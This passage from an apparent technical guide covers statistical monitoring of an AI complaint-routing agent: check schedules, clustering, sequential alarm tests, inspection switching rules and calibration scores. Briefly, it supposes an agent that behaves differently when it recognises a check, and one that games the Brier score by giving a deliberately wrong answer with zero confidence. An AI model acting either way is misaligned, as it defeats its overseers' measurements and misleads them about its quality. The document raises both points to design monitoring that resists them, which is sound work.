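More accurate estimates for individual systems don't necessarily lead to a better choice between them. With 250 labels, the score-based split had lower error than the proportional split for most systems. But with 100 labels per system, it picked the wrong system as the best of the 19 in 14.2% of trials, compared with 10.1% for the proportional split. A provider choosing between agents should therefore test on old data whether a sampling plan picks the right agent.

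*Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (Sargent, Sun and colleagues, 2026) deals with choosing cases one after another. It studies websites where users see answers from two models and vote for the better one. Such a site may keep choosing pairs that earlier votes left uncertain. The method weights each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would choose that pair at that moment, and uses an automated judge to make the estimates more precise. In synthetic experiments, it reduced evaluation costs by up to 53% without losing precision.

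They also prove that, with an imperfect judge, the estimates remain valid only if some random sampling continues. If the provider uses last week's errors to choose what the clerk checks this week, it should record each complaint's chance of selection and never let that chance fall to zero or close to it. A complaint with a 0.1% chance of selection represents 1,000 complaints in the estimate, so one error on such a complaint would add 10 percentage points to the month's estimated error rate.

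## How often to check and when to raise an alarm

The provider also has to decide when the clerk does her checks. Suppose she can check 200 of the agent's choices a month, or about 50 a week, and a faulty update makes the agent send half of all complaints to the wrong department. Someone happens to reverse the update three days later, after the agent has misdirected about 500 of 1,000 complaints. Whether the provider discovers the fault depends on the schedule of checks.

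### Four schedules

If the clerk checks 200 complaints on the first of every month, she will miss the faulty update unless it falls on that date. **Fixed intervals** are easy to organise, and US emissions rules also schedule audits of chimney monitors by the calendar. Fixed intervals suit slow deterioration, which will still be there at the next check. But anything that happens every month on the date of the check distorts the results. If bills go out on the first, the clerk will see an unusual number of billing complaints. Weighting can't correct for this, because complaints from other days have no chance of entering the sample.

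The provider could instead check a **constant share of traffic** by giving every complaint a 2% chance of selection. The clerk would check about 20 complaints from the three bad days and find about 10 errors. This schedule covers nights, weekends and billing days in proportion to their traffic, so the results need no weights. However, it covers rare cases poorly. If 100 complaints a month start arriving through a new app, the clerk will see about two of them each month, with a 13% chance of seeing none.

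**Triggered checks** deal with that problem. The provider orders extra checks when it installs a new model version, when a new kind of message appears, or when the agent's scores shift. *The First-Order Value of Free Covariates in Budgeted Risk Monitoring* (2026) describes earlier systems for this kind of budgeted monitoring, which monitor a model's inputs and request expert labels as needed. The extra checks also help to identify why scores have shifted. If the agent suddenly gives many more lines a high probability of being faulty, it may have broken down, or a storm may have damaged the cables.

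Triggers miss changes that leave the inputs and scores looking normal. Suppose a new router often drops its wireless signal, and customers describe this in the same words they use for a faulty line. The messages and the agent's probabilities look the same as before, but more of the probabilities are now wrong. The provider also shouldn't include triggered checks in its monthly error rate without weighting them, because they come from periods when it already expected trouble.

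Checking at **random times** prevents anyone from preparing. Staff who know the date may take more care that day, and an agent that can recognise a check might behave differently during it. The simplest protection is to choose the cases after the agent has answered, when it can no longer change its answers. Random times also avoid repeatedly landing on the same point in a weekly or monthly cycle, but they can leave long gaps. If each day has a one in thirty chance of being a checking day, there is a 13% chance of no check in the next 60 days. Choosing one random day in each week would keep the gaps under two weeks.

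For most providers, the best approach is probably to check a constant share of cases, chosen after the agent has answered, and to run extra checks after every known change. This can include the stratified draws described in the previous section.

### Why cases from the same day count for less

Like the commands from one agent run in the previous section, complaints from one day often go wrong together, for example because of a local outage that the agent mistakes for a billing problem. If the clerk checks $n$ complaints, with $m$ from each day and a within-day correlation of $\rho$, they are worth

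$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{n}{1+(m-1)\rho}$$

independent complaints. For 200 complaints from ten days, with a within-day correlation of 0.1, this gives $200/(1+19\times 0.1) = 200/2.9$, or about 69.

| 200 checks spread over | Checks per day | Equivalent independent checks |
|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 200 | 10 |
| 10 days | 20 | 69 |
| 20 days | 10 | 105 |
| 30 days | about 7 | 128 |

Adding checks on the same days doesn't help much. Checks from ten days can never give more information than $10/0.1 = 100$ independent ones, however many complaints the clerk checks. She would do better to check fewer complaints a day on more days. This limit applies only when the provider wants to generalise to other days. If it wants the error rate on those ten days alone, all 200 checks count in full.

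Ignoring the clustering leads to false alarms. Suppose the provider tests whether the error rate differs from 5% and treats the 200 complaints from ten days as independent. A test designed to give a false alarm 5% of the time would do so about 25% of the time. The provider can check for clustering by looking at how much the daily error rate varies. With 20 checks a day and a true rate of 5%, chance alone gives a standard deviation of about 4.9 percentage points. A within-day correlation of 0.1 would raise that to 8.3 points.

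### When the answers arrive late

Outcome delay is the time between an output and the moment its true answer is known. A clerk can check the agent's choice of department within minutes. But if the provider relies on repair records that take three weeks to close, even a perfect alarm can't react to a change in less than three weeks. If collecting enough answers takes another three weeks on top of that, the agent will have handled about 14,000 more complaints by the time the alarm goes off.

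Checking more cases shortens only the second part. The provider may therefore want two reference sources, a quick one for the alarm and a slower, more reliable one for the final judgement. For example, it could test a few lines on the day of the complaint and compare those tests with the repair records later.

### Why repeated looks mislead

An ordinary significance test assumes that someone fixed the number of cases in advance and looks at the result once. Suppose the provider instead tests its growing sample every week at the 5% level and raises an alarm the first time the result is significant. Each look gives chance another opportunity. *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, a 1978 paper on when to end a medical trial, gives the overall risk of a false alarm when nothing is wrong:

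| Looks at a 5% test | Chance of at least one false alarm |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |
| 100 | 37% |
| No limit | 100% |

The figures are for equally spaced checks of normally distributed results. The risk of a false alarm rises more slowly than it would with separate samples, because each check reuses the earlier cases. With ten separate samples, the risk would be 40%. But it never stops rising, so a provider that keeps checking will eventually raise an alarm about a good agent.

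*Who Drifted* (2026) compares methods for detecting changes in an automated judge. The researchers kept testing the judge on anchor cases to separate changes in the judge from changes in the system it was scoring. A rolling z-test, which repeatedly compares recent results with what is normal and which the paper calls the industry default, raised false alarms on 75% of the unchanged streams in one dataset and 67% in another. Page–Hinkley, an older change detector, kept false alarms down after tuning on extra data, but it missed a real change that made the judge slightly more lenient. A sequential test stayed within its false-alarm limit without such tuning and detected all the changes, provided it had enough anchor cases.

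### A test that can be read after every case

A sequential test is one that the provider may read after every new checked case without raising its false-alarm rate. The simplest kind keeps a running measure of evidence. Suppose the provider accepts an error rate of 5% and wants an alarm if it rises to 10%. After each check, it divides the probability of the result at a 10% error rate by its probability at a 5% rate. This is a likelihood ratio. An error gives $0.10/0.05 = 2$, and a correct choice gives $0.90/0.95 = 0.947$. The provider starts with evidence of 1 and multiplies it by each new ratio, so after $t$ checks with $k$ errors the evidence is

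$$E_t = 2^k \times 0.947^{\,t-k}$$

The alarm goes off as soon as the evidence, $E_t$, reaches 20. Half the choices are wrong on the three days after the faulty update, and ten checks that find five errors and five correct choices raise $E_t$ from 1 to 24. A clerk who checks a constant share of traffic would reach ten checks on the second day.

The threshold of 20 comes from a property of fair bets. If the true error rate is 5%, the average ratio is

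$$0.05 \times 2 + 0.95 \times 0.947 = 0.10 + 0.90 = 1$$

so the evidence neither grows nor shrinks on average, whatever has happened before. Think of it as the money of a gambler who starts with 1 and bets that the agent is worse than it should be. Suppose he stops if he ever has 20, and let $q$ be the chance that this happens. His average final amount is at least $20q$, but no way of stopping a fair game can bring the average above 1. So $q$ is at most 1/20, or 5%, even if the provider looks after every case for years. This result is known as Ville's inequality. The limit also holds if the true rate is below 5%, because the game is then unfavourable to the gambler.

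If the error rate is 10% from the start of the test, the logarithm of the evidence grows by $0.1\ln 2 + 0.9\ln 0.947 = 0.0207$ per case on average. It has to reach $\ln 20 = 3.00$, which takes about $3.00/0.0207 = 145$ checked cases. (The real average is slightly higher, because the last error usually carries the evidence past 20.) That many checks take three weeks at 50 a week, or fifteen weeks at 10 a week. The number of cases needed varies a lot by chance, and roughly one test in ten would need more than 300. At an error rate of 20%, the same calculation gives 31 cases.

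The test can miss smaller changes. At an error rate of 7%, the logarithm of the evidence falls slightly with each case on average, so the provider may never get an alarm even though the agent is worse than it should be. One solution is to run two tests, for example against 7% and against 10%, and raise the alarm when the average of their evidence reaches 20. An average of fair bets is still a fair bet, so the 5% limit on false alarms holds. If the true rate is 10%, the second test needs to reach at most 40 instead of 20, which takes about 34 more cases.

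The same approach works for stated probabilities. If the agent gives a line a 0.3 probability of being faulty, and the provider suspects that the right figure is 0.4, the ratio is $0.4/0.3 = 1.33$ if the line turns out to be faulty and $0.6/0.7 = 0.86$ if it turns out to be sound. If the agent is right, the ratio again averages 1. Unlike counting errors, this method doesn't raise an alarm over a run of difficult complaints as long as the agent gives suitable probabilities for them.

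### When the agent gets worse later

The figure of 145 cases assumes that the agent was bad from the start. If it was good for a while, the evidence against it will have shrunk, so a later decline takes longer to detect. After 200 checks with ten errors, the evidence is about 0.035. If the error rate then doubles to 10%, the evidence takes about 307 more cases to reach 20, or six weeks at 50 a week. After a full year of good results, it would take about 45 weeks.

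The provider can avoid this by restarting the test whenever the evidence falls below 1. The evidence is set back to 1 before the next case, so an old success can't offset a new error. But each restart creates another opportunity for a false alarm, just as repeated looks do, and over a long enough period one becomes certain. So the provider has to choose how often it can tolerate a false alarm. The table gives approximate averages for the test of 5% against 10%, at 50 checks a week.

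| Alarm when evidence reaches | False alarm every | Time to notice a rise to 10% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1,300 checks (six months) | 110 checks (two weeks) |
| 200 | 15,000 checks (nearly six years) | 220 checks (four to five weeks) |

Raising the threshold tenfold makes false alarms more than ten times rarer but only doubles the detection delay. If a false alarm means taking the agent out of service, the higher threshold seems worth it. A provider that responds to an alarm by running another 100 checks can use the lower one.

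*Which Loans, Not How Many* (2026) uses restarted tests to monitor models that predict loan defaults. In a recession, defaults rise among all borrowers, which would set off a test of the overall rate. The paper's test takes the number of defaults each month as given and checks only which loans defaulted. It can therefore detect that the model's probabilities no longer separate good loans from bad ones as they should, but by design it does not detect a general rise in defaults. A bank that also wants to detect such a rise needs a second test.

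An alarm comes after the change that caused it, so the provider may want to know which past decisions to review. *When Your Model Stops Working* (Farran, 2026) presents a sequential test that also estimates when the change happened. On a standard simulated benchmark, the test detected changes about as often as the best alternatives, but it took much longer when the change was local.

### Testing weather forecasts day by day

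For the tests so far, someone has to name the suspected error in advance. Arnold, Henzi and Ziegel (2021), in *Sequentially valid tests for forecast calibration*, use past cases to decide what to bet on. Their method is for forecasts that give a probability for every possible value of, say, tomorrow's temperature. For each day they record the probability the forecast gave to temperatures up to the one that occurred, which is called the probability integral transform (PIT). If the forecast gave a 30% chance of 12°C or less and the temperature was 12°C, the day's value is 0.3. If the forecasts are calibrated, these values spread evenly between 0 and 1. Too many high values mean the forecasts are too cold, and too many near both 0 and 1 mean they are too confident.

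Each day, the method fits a curve to the earlier values, scaled so that the area under it is 1. That day's factor is the curve's height at the new value. If the earlier values bunched near 1 and the new one is also near 1, the curve is high there and the evidence grows. If the values are evenly spread, the average height is 1, so the bet is fair and Ville's inequality applies. Such a factor is called an e-value.

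Arnold and colleagues took ECMWF's ensemble forecasts of temperature, wind gusts and rain for 22 German weather stations, corrected them with a statistical model fitted to the years up to 2008, and tested the corrected forecasts from 2009 to March 2014. For wind at Schwerin one day ahead, the values for the whole period looked almost evenly spread, and the evidence of miscalibration at the end was close to zero. But at the end of 2011 it had been above 10 million. The forecasts had been biased one way until then and the other way afterwards, so a single test at the end would have missed both errors.

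This result seems unlikely to be luck, even among 198 series (22 stations, three variables and three lead times). If the forecasts were calibrated, the chance of evidence reaching 10 million in any of the series would be at most about one in 50,000. On the island of Helgoland, the evidence on temperature rose from January to June each year, when the forecasts were too cold, and stalled for the rest of the year, when they were fairly good. The statistical model's separate settings for April to September and October to March didn't match that pattern.

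At Schwerin, the evidence against the forecasts fell after 2011 even though they were still wrong, because the method was still betting on the old error. Falling evidence therefore doesn't mean that a model has recovered. The provider should also look at recent results, or use a restarted test.

Sequential tests allow checks at any time but are somewhat less sensitive than standard tests. In simulations with 360 cases, they found errors about as often as standard tests when they could stop at the first alarm, but less often when the researchers used only the evidence at the end.

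### Why delayed outcomes break the simple product

Multiplying the evidence from successive bets is safe only if each bet is fair given everything that has already happened. With next-day forecasts, yesterday's outcome is known before today's bet. But with monthly forecasts of inflation a year ahead, eleven earlier bets are still open when each new one is placed, and the same event can decide all of them.

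Suppose one price shock determines whether twelve open forecasts fail, and each has a 5% chance of failing. The provider's simple test multiplies its evidence by $2^{12} = 4{,}096$ if the shock comes and by $0.947^{12} = 0.52$ if it doesn't. The average multiplier is about 205 instead of 1, so one shock can set off an alarm even when the forecasts are perfectly calibrated.

Grob, Daniele and Ziegel (2026), in *Sequentially valid inference for probabilistic inflation forecasts*, describe two repairs. Both start by splitting the forecasts into chains. For forecasts twelve months ahead, the January forecasts form one chain, the February forecasts another, and so on. Within a chain, each outcome is known by the time of the next forecast, so multiplying the evidence is valid. The test then averages the evidence from the twelve chains. But because new information reaches the chains at different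 times, the average can still exceed the usual threshold too often.

The first repair, which they use, averages the highest value each chain has reached so far and raises the threshold for that average. For outcomes $h$ steps ahead, the threshold is multiplied by $e\ln h$, where $e$ is about 2.718. With a 1% limit on false alarms, it rises from 100 to about 299 for forecasts three months ahead and 675 for twelve months.

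The second repair keeps the threshold but multiplies the evidence by the worst possible result of the bets still open. Grob and colleagues warn that this can be very conservative, because a flexible curve may come close to zero somewhere. With the provider's fixed bet of 5% against 10%, the correction would lower the evidence by only about 5%, because each chain has one open bet and a single case can't multiply the evidence by less than 0.947.

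Both repairs also leave each chain with few cases. Grob and colleagues had 175 monthly forecasts for the euro area. At twelve months ahead, that leaves about fourteen per chain, and the method needs the first of those to choose its bets. For one simple model, which forecasts inflation from its recent average, a standard test on all the data gave a p-value of 0.01 while the sequential evidence stayed flat. The sequential test may have been too weak to find a real error. But the standard test assumes independent cases, and overlapping forecasts are not independent, so its p-value may be too small.

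Sequential testing still detected large errors. The researchers tested nine models on inflation in the United States, the euro area and Switzerland, at one, three, six and twelve months ahead. At one month ahead, the standard test gave no reason for concern (p = 0.815) about a euro-area model that summarises about twenty economic series in a few common factors. The sequential evidence against this model stayed near 1 for most of the period, then rose sharply from late 2022, reaching about 10 million, because its forecasts had become too confident. At longer horizons, the evidence against it reached between $10^{12}$ and $10^{25}$, despite the loss of power. A bank monitoring the evidence at the time could have stopped relying on the model's stated uncertainty before the period ended.

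The provider doesn't always need these fixes. When a customer complains, the line is already either faulty or sound, even if the repair record arrives late. The provider can therefore wait for the records to close and then process the cases in the order of the complaints. The alarm comes later but is still valid, as long as each case would still be a fair bet if the earlier answers were known. Forecasts of who will cancel next quarter are like the inflation forecasts, because one competitor's price cut can affect all the open cases.

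Complaints from the same day can also make the product of the ratios invalid, because one outage may cause several errors. A safe option is to average each day's ratios and multiply only these daily averages. With ten checks each weekday and a within-day correlation of 0.1, though, noticing a rise from 5% to 10% would take about fourteen weeks instead of three. The provider could instead compare daily error counts under a statistical model that allows for good and bad days. That would be faster, but the limit on false alarms would depend on that model being right.

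### Inspection rules from manufacturing

Factories have long had to decide how closely to check suppliers with good or bad records. In acceptance sampling, an inspector checks a sample from each delivery, or lot, and accepts the lot if the sample contains no more than a set number of defects. ISO's *Sampling procedures for inspection by attributes* (2026) is the current international standard. According to NIST, the US standards institute, ISO adopted the system from an American military standard in 1974. ISO says the system can also be used for records and administrative procedures.

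Inspection begins at a normal level. Tightened inspection makes a lot harder to accept, and reduced inspection uses smaller samples. SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)* gives the conditions for moving between them:

| Change | Condition |
|---|---|
| Normal to tightened | 2 of 5 or fewer consecutive lots fail |
| Tightened to normal | 5 consecutive lots pass |
| Normal to reduced | The switching score, which builds up over a run of good lots, reaches 30 |
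| Reduced to normal | 1 lot fails |
| Tightened to no further inspection | 5 lots fail under tightened inspection |

After the last of these, the customer stops accepting lots based on samples until the supplier has fixed the cause. The US Department of Defense's *MIL-STD-1916*, a related American standard, requires inspection to restart at the tightened level. The 2026 edition of the ISO standard adds a further reward for a good record by letting inspectors skip some lots entirely. They must choose these lots at random so that the supplier can't tell which ones will be skipped.

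The provider could treat each week's complaints as a lot. Suppose the clerk checks 50 and the week passes if she finds no more than five errors. At an error rate of 5%, about 4% of weeks fail, and the provider would wrongly move to tightened inspection about once every four years. At 10%, 38% of weeks fail, and the provider would move to tightened inspection after five to six weeks on average. The restarted test with a threshold of 200 gives slightly fewer false alarms and detects the higher error rate slightly sooner, because it uses the exact number of errors, while under the lot rule a week with six errors counts the same as a week with twenty. But the lot rule is easier to explain, and it covers what to do after good results as well as bad ones.

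These rules assume a fairly stable process, since ten good lots are useful evidence about the eleventh only if the process stays much the same. The ISO standard is for a continuing series of lots from one producer using one production process, and it requires separate treatment of different processes. An AI agent can change suddenly and completely when someone installs a new model or rewrites its instructions, and the old version's good record is then weak evidence about the new one. The provider should therefore treat each new version as a new process and start again at normal inspection, even if the old version had qualified for reduced inspection. It should do the same when a new kind of complaint starts to arrive, even if the agent hasn't changed.

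A factory can also send a bad lot back, but by the time the clerk has checked a week's complaints, the agent has already passed them on, and the customers in the wrong queue have been waiting for days. For choices that are hard to reverse, the provider would have to hold the agent's outputs until the sample has passed, which gives up much of the speed the agent was meant to provide.

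## Testing whether stated probabilities match observed frequencies

Suppose the provider uses two agents, A and B, in different regions. Both estimate the probability that a customer's line is faulty, and technicians test 200 lines in each region. Each agent gave probabilities of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8, each to 50 of the tested lines.

| Stated probability | Lines tested, per agent | Faulty lines, A | Faulty lines, B |
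|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 50 | 10 (20%) | 5 (10%) |
| 0.4 | 50 | 20 (40%) | 10 (20%) |
| 0.6 | 50 | 30 (60%) | 15 (30%) |
| 0.8 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 20 (40%) |
| All | 200 | 100 (50%) | 50 (25%) |

A is perfectly calibrated in this sample, while B's probabilities are all twice as high as they should be. The quickest way to detect this is to compare totals. B's 200 probabilities add up to 100 expected faults, and the technicians found 50. If B's probabilities were right and the lines failed independently, the number of faults would have a variance of

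$$\sum_i p_i(1-p_i) = 50 \times (0.16+0.24+0.24+0.16) = 40$$

and a standard deviation of 6.3. The shortfall of 50 is 7.9 standard deviations, far too much to be luck. Even if faults clustered by day and this tripled the variance, it would be 4.6 standard deviations. A provider that wants to repeat the comparison every week needs one of the sequential tests from the previous section.

### Reliability diagrams

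A reliability diagram plots the stated probability on the horizontal axis and the observed frequency on the vertical axis. The points of a calibrated forecaster lie on the diagonal, as A's four points do. B's points lie on a straight line half as steep, which rises only from 0.1 to 0.4. If the points were above the diagonal on the left and below it on the right, the probabilities would be too extreme.

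Each point needs a margin for sampling error. With 50 lines, the observed frequency of a calibrated agent has a standard deviation of about 0.057 at a probability of 0.2 or 0.8, and 0.069 at 0.4 or 0.6. B's leftmost point is 1.8 standard deviations too low, and a calibrated agent would be at least that far off there in about one sample in twenty, but B's rightmost point is 7 standard deviations too low. A provider that tested only the lines with low probabilities could easily miss B's miscalibration.

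*SignalCount* (Agius-D'Arrigo, Ju and colleagues, 2026) gives a much larger example. Its system estimates how many records in a database meet a written criterion, such as "stopped metformin because blood sugar stayed high". The decision model Jev scores each record, and a table converts the score into the probability that a language model judge would accept the record. The researchers compared 1.66 million of these probabilities with the judge's verdicts. Where the average probability was 0.13, the judge accepted 10% of records; at 0.55 it accepted 53%, and at 0.98 it accepted 95%. With so many records, chance can't explain even these small gaps. However, because the judge is also a model, the comparison can't show whether its verdicts were right.

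A forecaster can rank cases well and still give probabilities far from the observed frequencies. Lin (2026), in *Language-Model Ratings of Depression Reflect the Rater More Than the Patient*, compared language models' ratings of interviews with a standard questionnaire. In their typical set-ups, two of the models ranked people with a positive questionnaire result above people without one almost equally well (0.81 and 0.80 on the measure of discrimination defined earlier). But among 100 people, about 30 of whom had a positive result, one model would flag 24 and the other 80.

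### Why the Brier score rewards honest probabilities

The Brier score is the average of $(p-y)^2$, where $p$ is the stated probability and $y$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A line with a probability of 0.8 adds 0.04 if it is faulty and 0.64 if it is sound. For a group of lines with the same $p$, of which a share $f$ is faulty, the average is

$$f(1-p)^2 + (1-f)p^2 = (p-f)^2 + f(1-f)$$

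A's four groups score 0.16, 0.24, 0.24 and 0.16, so A's Brier score is 0.20. B's groups score 0.10, 0.20, 0.30 and 0.40, which average 0.25.

The same formula shows why a forecaster can't improve its expected score by lying. If $f$ is the true probability of a fault, the forecaster's choice of $p$ affects only the first term, which is zero when $p=f$ and positive otherwise. Statisticians call a score with this property proper. The average absolute error isn't proper. For a line with a 30% chance of being faulty, the honest answer of 0.3 has an expected absolute error of $0.3\times0.7+0.7\times0.3=0.42$, but an answer of 0 has an expected error of only 0.30.

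Scoring confidence in an answer takes more care, because the agent also chooses the answer. Under the Brier score alone, an agent could deliberately send a billing complaint to the sales department, state a confidence of 0, and get a perfect score. Kong, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration without Ground Truth*, use a score that prevents this by subtracting 1 whenever the answer is right:

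$$\ell = -z + (c-z)^2$$

Here $c$ is the confidence and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If an answer has a chance $q$ of being right and the agent states $c=q$, the expected score is $-q+q(1-q)=-q^2$. Lower scores are better, so the agent does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its confidence honestly.

### Splitting the Brier score

Suppose each probability $p_k$ was given to $n_k$ of the $n$ cases, the event happened in a share $f_k$ of those, and $\bar f$ is the base rate, the share over all cases. Then the Brier score is

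$$\underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(p_k-f_k)^2}_{\text{reliability}} \;-\; \underbrace{\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}(f_k-\bar f)^2}_{\text{resolution}} \;+\; \underbrace{\bar f(1-\bar f)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

The reliability term measures the squared distance from the diagonal, so lower is better, despite its name. Resolution measures how much the groups' frequencies differ from the base rate. Uncertainty depends only on the cases and is highest when the event happens half the time.

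| | A | B | B with every probability halved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | 0 | 0.075 | 0 |
| Resolution | 0.05 | 0.0125 | 0.0125 |
| Uncertainty | 0.25 | 0.1875 | 0.1875 |
| **Brier score** | **0.20** | **0.25** | **0.175** |

A forecaster that always stated B's base rate of 25% would have no reliability error and no resolution, so it would score 0.1875. B scores worse, even though its probabilities help distinguish faulty lines from sound ones. Halving those probabilities lowers B's score to 0.175, so the provider should correct B before considering a replacement.

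Faults are rarer in B's region, which makes a low score easier to get, so the corrected B's score, though also better than A's 0.20, doesn't show that B is the better forecaster. A's score is 20% lower than it would be if A always stated the base rate for its region, while the corrected B's is only 7% lower. This is another reason to test two agents on the same lines when choosing between them.

A correction may not work as well on other cases. In Lin's study, setting each model's cut-off with 40 labelled people raised its accuracy from 61% to 75%. But when Lin subtracted each model's average error in the first set of interviews from its scores in a second set, the median share of people flagged fell from 51% to 23%, well below the correct share, which was 34% according to the questionnaire. The provider should therefore test a halved B on new lines before relying on it.

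### Expected calibration error

The expected calibration error (ECE) is the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency, weighted by group size:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,|p_k-f_k|$$

The ECE is 0 for A and $(0.1+0.2+0.3+0.4)/4=0.25$ for B. B's Brier score is also 0.25, but this is a coincidence. The ECE is easier to interpret, since it means that B's probabilities are off by 25 percentage points on average, but it doesn't show in which direction. *ConfidenceBench* (2026), a benchmark of language models' confidence, therefore also reports the plain average of $p-y$, which is positive when a model is overconfident. For B this is +0.25.

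Most models state many different probabilities, so researchers sort cases into bins, such as 0 to 0.1 and 0.1 to 0.2, and compare the average stated probability with the observed frequency in each bin. The result depends on the bins. For example, an agent might give half its lines a 0.2 probability of being faulty and the other half 0.8, when half the lines in each group are faulty. The expected calibration error (ECE) is then 0.3 if each group has its own bin and zero if all the lines share one bin. Splitting a bin can never lower the ECE, and if every line had its own bin, even A's ECE would be 0.40.

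A low ECE can also come from having many easy cases. *Fact-Checking with Large Language Models via Probabilistic Certainty and Consistency* (2026) warns that a model that is nearly always right can get a deceptively low ECE by always stating high confidence. If an agent is right 95% of the time and always states 0.99, its ECE is only 0.04, even though it states the same confidence for right and wrong answers. In Agius-D'Arrigo and colleagues' data, 83% of the records scored so low that the system gave them a probability of zero, and the judge accepted only 0.4% of those. The ECE was 0.008 over all records and 0.028 when those records were excluded.

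### A perfect forecaster looks miscalibrated in a small sample

The four frequencies in A's table match its probabilities exactly, which real samples rarely do. A perfectly calibrated agent would produce those exact counts in only about one sample in 3,900. In the others, some groups would have too many faults and some too few. These errors would cancel in a plain average, but the ECE takes absolute values, so they add up. With $n$ cases in a group, the average absolute gap due to luck alone is about

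$$0.8\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

For a perfectly calibrated agent that uses A's four probabilities equally often, this gives the following averages.

| Cases per group | Cases in total | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0.11 |
| 50 | 200 | 0.05 |
| 200 | 800 | 0.025 |
| 1,250 | 5,000 | 0.01 |

A provider that tested 200 lines and required an ECE below 0.05 would therefore reject a flawless agent about half the time.

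The bias is much smaller for a badly calibrated agent. B's observed frequencies are so far below its probabilities that chance rarely pushes them above, so a chance error is as likely to shrink the gap as to widen it. *Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (2020) found in simulations that the bias was larger for better-calibrated models and smaller samples. The ECE therefore understates the difference between well-calibrated and badly calibrated models.

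*The Confidence Trap* (2026) measured how sample size affected the ECE of DeepSeek-8B, using 771 sentences from a test of gender bias. The model's average ECE was 0.263 in samples of 50 and 0.240 in samples of 500. The drop is small, as expected for a model this poorly calibrated. The larger problem with samples of 50 was the spread between them, which had a standard deviation of 0.038. The standard deviation for samples of 500 was 0.008, but those samples shared many of the same sentences, so new sentences would have given a larger spread.

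One remedy, used in *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019), is to estimate the bias and subtract it. This is simplest for squared gaps, where luck adds $f(1-f)/n$ to each group on average. Subtracting $f(1-f)/(n-1)$, calculated from the observed $f$, gives an unbiased estimate and lowers B's reliability term from 0.075 to 0.071. A's falls from 0 to −0.004. A corrected estimate must be able to go below zero to average zero for a perfect forecaster.

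*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* instead chooses the number of bins based on the data. It keeps adding bins as long as the observed frequency rises from each bin to the next. This reduces the bias but can't remove it for a perfectly calibrated model, because the estimated error is never negative. *Human-Alignment, Calibration, and Activation Patterns in Large Language Model Uncertainty* (2026) uses this method for all its calibration measurements.

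The provider can also simulate how large the ECE would be by chance if the agent's 200 probabilities were correct. It generates random outcomes from those probabilities thousands of times and calculates the ECE each time. For probabilities like A's and B's, the simulated ECE would average 0.05 and rarely exceed 0.09. B's actual ECE of 0.25 is well above that range.

### How many labels it takes to compare two models

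Kong and colleagues measured how many labelled questions it takes to tell which of two models is better calibrated. In each of three families of small open models, they compared the base model with the version trained further to follow instructions, which was more overconfident. For each of three sets of multiple-choice questions, they drew 1,000 random samples of various sizes and calculated both models' expected calibration error (ECE) on every sample. They then found the smallest sample size at which the base model had the lower ECE in at least 97.5% of samples. This averaged between 48 and 197 questions in eight of the nine comparisons, and 750 in the ninth.

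The number of questions needed to compare two models' calibration depends mainly on how different the models are. About 49 questions were enough for two Llama models with expected calibration errors (ECEs) of 0.02 and 0.25 on one question set. Comparing two Ministral models with ECEs of 0.13 and 0.17 took 750 questions.

Even 750 labels are probably too few for new questions. The error margins in the paper imply that this set had only about 1,220 questions, so samples of 750 shared most of their questions and differed less than independent samples would. Correcting for this raises the estimate to roughly 850 to 1,950 labels. A provider comparing two well-calibrated agents will probably need many more than 200 labels, because the gap between the agents will be small and the bias in the ECE will be large.

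Comparing two models' probabilities can show that at least one model is miscalibrated, even without checking any cases. In an example from Kong and colleagues, one model assigns a 10% chance to half of all cases and 70% to the other half, while a second assigns 50% to every case. Their averages are 40% and 50%, and the event's actual frequency can't match both. If the provider has good reason to trust the second model, it can adjust the first. Kong and colleagues used base models this way to correct the instruction-trained ones. For Qwen3-8B on one question set, this reduced the ECE from 0.127 to 0.035 without any labels, compared with 0.019 for the best correction that used labels. B has the same kind of problem. Its probabilities average 50%, so repair records showing that about 25% of such lines are faulty would be enough to refute them.

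### Passing by stating the base rate

An agent that always states the base rate is perfectly calibrated, but the Brier score distinguishes it from one that predicts each outcome correctly. In an example from Foster and Hart (2023), it rains every other day. A forecaster who says 100% on rainy days and 0% on dry days gets a perfect Brier score of 0, while one who always says 50% scores 0.25.

In a finite sample, the uninformed forecaster can even look better calibrated than the informed one. If the true probabilities of a fault are 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 for 50 lines each, an agent that knows them has an average ECE of 0.05. An agent that always says 0.5 has an average ECE of about 0.025, because its forecasts form one group of 200 instead of four groups of 50. *A Perfectly Truthful Calibration Measure* gives the more extreme example described earlier, in which an expert never repeats a forecast,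 and proves that the problem affects every calibration measure known before it. On these measures, replacing all of a forecaster's probabilities with their average never raises the error, whatever the outcomes.

The paper's remedy is the averaged two-bin calibration error. A cut-off $q$ between 0 and 1 splits the cases into those with stated probabilities below $q$ and the rest. In each part, we add up the differences $p-y$ and square the total. We then add the two squares, divide by the square of the number of cases, and average the result over all values of $q$.

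For A, the differences add up to zero in every group, so the measure is 0. For B, the four groups' totals are 5, 10, 15 and 20. A cut-off between 0.2 and 0.4 gives $5^2+45^2=2{,}050$, one between 0.4 and 0.6 gives 1,450, and one between 0.6 and 0.8 gives 1,300. A cut-off below 0.2 or above 0.8 leaves all the cases together and gives $50^2=2{,}500$. The average is 1,960, and dividing by $200^2$ gives 0.049.

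The two-bin measure avoids rewarding an agent for always stating the base rate because it never divides by the number of cases in a part. Luck therefore adds the same amount of error on average, however the forecasts split the cases. With the ordinary squared gaps, luck adds a similar amount for each group, so an agent can reduce its error by using fewer groups. If the provider draws 200 lines at random from a region with these four true probabilities in equal shares, an agent that knows them has an average error of 0.004 on the ordinary squared measure, while an agent that always says 0.5 has 0.00125. On the two-bin measure, the informed agent's average error is 0.001 and the other's is still 0.00125.

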